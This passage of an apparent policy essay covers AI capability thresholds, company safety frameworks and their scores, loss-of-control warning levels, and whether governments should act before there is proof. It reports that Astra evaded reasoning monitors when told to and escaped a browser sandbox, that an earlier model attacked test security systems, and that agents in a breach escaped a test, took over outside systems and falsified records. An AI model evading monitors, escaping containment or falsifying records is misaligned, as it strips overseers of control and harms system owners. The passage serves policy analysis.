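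Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the company considered Astra Critical. Part of the evidence was a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. That score probably exaggerates Astra's ability, because the model had seen some old flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

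The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

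Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got less alarming results. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A strict reader could have argued that Astra wasn't yet Critical, because one browser and one operating system are hardly "many" systems. OpenAI's rules allow for a judgement based on all the evidence, and OpenAI chose to be cautious.

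### Did the threshold stop anything?

To its credit, OpenAI kept its definition of Critical when a model met it, but what the definition required OpenAI to do was less clear. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only of models that it rated "high" or below after adding safeguards. By April 2025, the rule instead required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it also decides when the halt ends.

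It's hard to find a day on which the rule clearly required a halt. In early August, OpenAI had not ruled out the Critical level, but it had not confirmed it either. By the time it confirmed the level on 1 September, it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It promised a revision on 18 August, but it appears to have rated and released Astra under the old version.

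OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach, and the delay to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. The breach seems to have slowed development at least as much as the threshold did.

*Path to Astra* also gives no passing score for the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, although other filters might still stop the attack. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

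Monitoring written reasoning became a weaker safeguard as OpenAI's model became more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. But Astra behaved better in tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

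Since then, OpenAI has begun to shift the burden of proof to developers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation. Work would then continue only if the developer could show that it is safe, whereas a threshold lets work continue until a test shows danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and use, and reports that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

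### Marks for the rulebooks

OpenAI's framework is more specific than many. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored them on 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion.

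| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could probably triple the median score, to 54%, by copying one another's best practices. But thresholds belong mostly to the analysis of risks, where a company that copied every best practice would get only 39%. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most said that they "may consider" important steps, such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

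The assessment covers written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't measure how safe a company is. A careless company with a good policy department could outscore a careful one that writes little. SaferAI also helped to develop the standard it used to score the companies. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would give the scores less weight.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar verdict by a different method. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, with evidence collected up to 3 June. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks and cover the same four areas as the SaferAI study. Anthropic received a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and clearer authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, for example,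 an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them.

### Why pledges to pause got weaker

The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

A reasonable argument for such conditions is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, one company's pause prevents little harm and gives business to a less careful company. OpenAI's version allows weaker safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the least careful company would largely determine how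 careful everyone else had to be. If its filters stopped 60% of attacks, a company whose filters stopped 95% could let that rate fall to 65% and still be more protective.

A company with a weaker pledge may still pause. OpenAI slowed its training within weeks of the index's publication, without waiting for its competitors. According to chief executive Sam Altman, the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders can't predict when a company will feel that way or check whether the feeling came too late. In the same month, Anthropic concluded that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

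Shared thresholds could remove companies' fear of losing to a less careful rival. By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity and other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, then

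perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Developers can calculate perplexity for almost any language model, but the result depends on the text they choose and on how their software divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

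### What governments do with the evidence

Governments have so far relied heavily on thresholds that companies write for themselves. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing four systemic risks. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them for violating it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

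A law that holds developers to their own safety commitments makes those commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A commitment to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to pause at a score of 41%. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, shortly after California's law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its own safety commitments. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

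Company frameworks also leave out risks that are hard to measure. OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five conditions, including that tests can track the risk and that the harm is immediate or impossible to repair. Slow manipulation of public opinion fails at least one of these conditions, however much damage it might eventually do.

Governments can also act without a published threshold. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the order used export-control powers and cited national security. The order was a much stronger response than anything in the company frameworks, but outsiders can't tell what evidence would have led to a different decision.

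There doesn't appear to be a documented case of a government changing its official guidance because a monitored indicator rose or crossed a threshold. California came closest when its governor asked for new recommendations on loss-of-control incidents, but he was responding to a few well-known hackings over the summer rather than to a change in an indicator. No one has shown that the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count, METR's time horizons or Concordia's Risk Index caused a particular rule to change. These measures may have influenced officials in ways that left no public record.

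### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn governments about attacks before they happen. They list the signs they would expect to see beforehand, such as troops moving towards a border, and watch for them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply this method to AI. They define an indicator as a behaviour that would signal a loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

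They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goals
- manipulating people or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

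The number and pattern of indications determine the warning level. The institute describes five warning levels above a Level 0 for normal operation.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
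| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and there is large-scale harm that is hard to contain |

The scale gives officials common terms, but two careful people could still rate the same event differently. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents also took over outside systems, falsified some records and caused real harm, which seems closer to Level 4. It isn't clear whether an event must meet all the Level 4 conditions or only some. The indicators also overlap, so one agent that lied to avoid being switched off might count under scheming, deception and self-preservation.

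The Observatory's hundreds of monthly reports would probably justify Level 3, if most of them are accurate. But the published levels don't specify how many incidents count as "widespread" or which official must act when the level rises. The institute plans to publish specific measures later. Until then, the scale can be used to warn people, but not to determine when officials must act.

### Should governments act before there is proof?

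Any threshold reflects a view about how much evidence should come before action. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against demanding too much evidence. They agree that good policy needs evidence, but they object that companies can use calls for more of it to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s.

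The available evidence is also biased. Developers decide what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable or have happened before. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect new and diffuse risks, even serious ones. Casper and colleagues propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting duties, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Waiting for incidents is especially dangerous if the first one could be irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% chance of the worst loss-of-control scenario should make the risk a national priority.

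But tobacco is an imperfect comparison. By the mid-1960s, doctors had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and the companies disputed it. For AI catastrophes, much of the evidence doesn't exist. Choosing examples where the warnings proved correct also leaves out technologies that people feared for no good reason. The 5% is a guess, so it can't show that the danger is real.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue instead that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is greater than zero. They think invented probabilities can't justify drastic rules, which have harms of their own. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, for example, those companies would gain power, a failure at any of them would affect everyone, and defenders would have fewer tools. Narayanan and Kapoor favour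 resilience, which means strengthening the defences that would limit harm whatever its source. Faster software repairs, for instance, help against human hackers even if rogue AI never appears.

OpenAI's own account supports part of this argument. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to defend computer systems. The breach at Hugging Face can also count as a success for resilience, since the company detected the intruders itself.

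But the breach also makes it harder to call every loss-of-control risk speculative. Agents have now escaped a test and attacked a company, though it is still unclear how far such an event could go. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital may need months to install a software patch, while Astra went from source code to a working attack on an operating system in half a day. Stronger defences against a new pathogen might limit the deaths without preventing a catastrophe.

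A simple calculation shows why the two sides struggle to agree. Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The restriction pays for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it is above 2%. After four years without a catastrophe, Alice and Bob, the two analysts with different priors, put that chance at about 7% and 0.1%. The restriction would therefore prevent average losses of about $3.6 billion a year by Alice's estimate and $50 million by Bob's.

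People who disagree about catastrophic AI risks could more easily agree on a rule that produces evidence and imposes little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor also want better monitoring and reporting of AI failures, so the two sides disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions. A threshold can help settle that disagreement, because someone who opposes a restriction today can still say in advance what result would change their mind. For cyberattacks, that result might be a model taking over a network while a competent security team is defending it. For biological weapons, it might be a large trial in which most novices with AI finish the laboratory work and most novices without it fail. It's much harder to think of a test result that would persuade a sceptic that people are about to lose control of AI.
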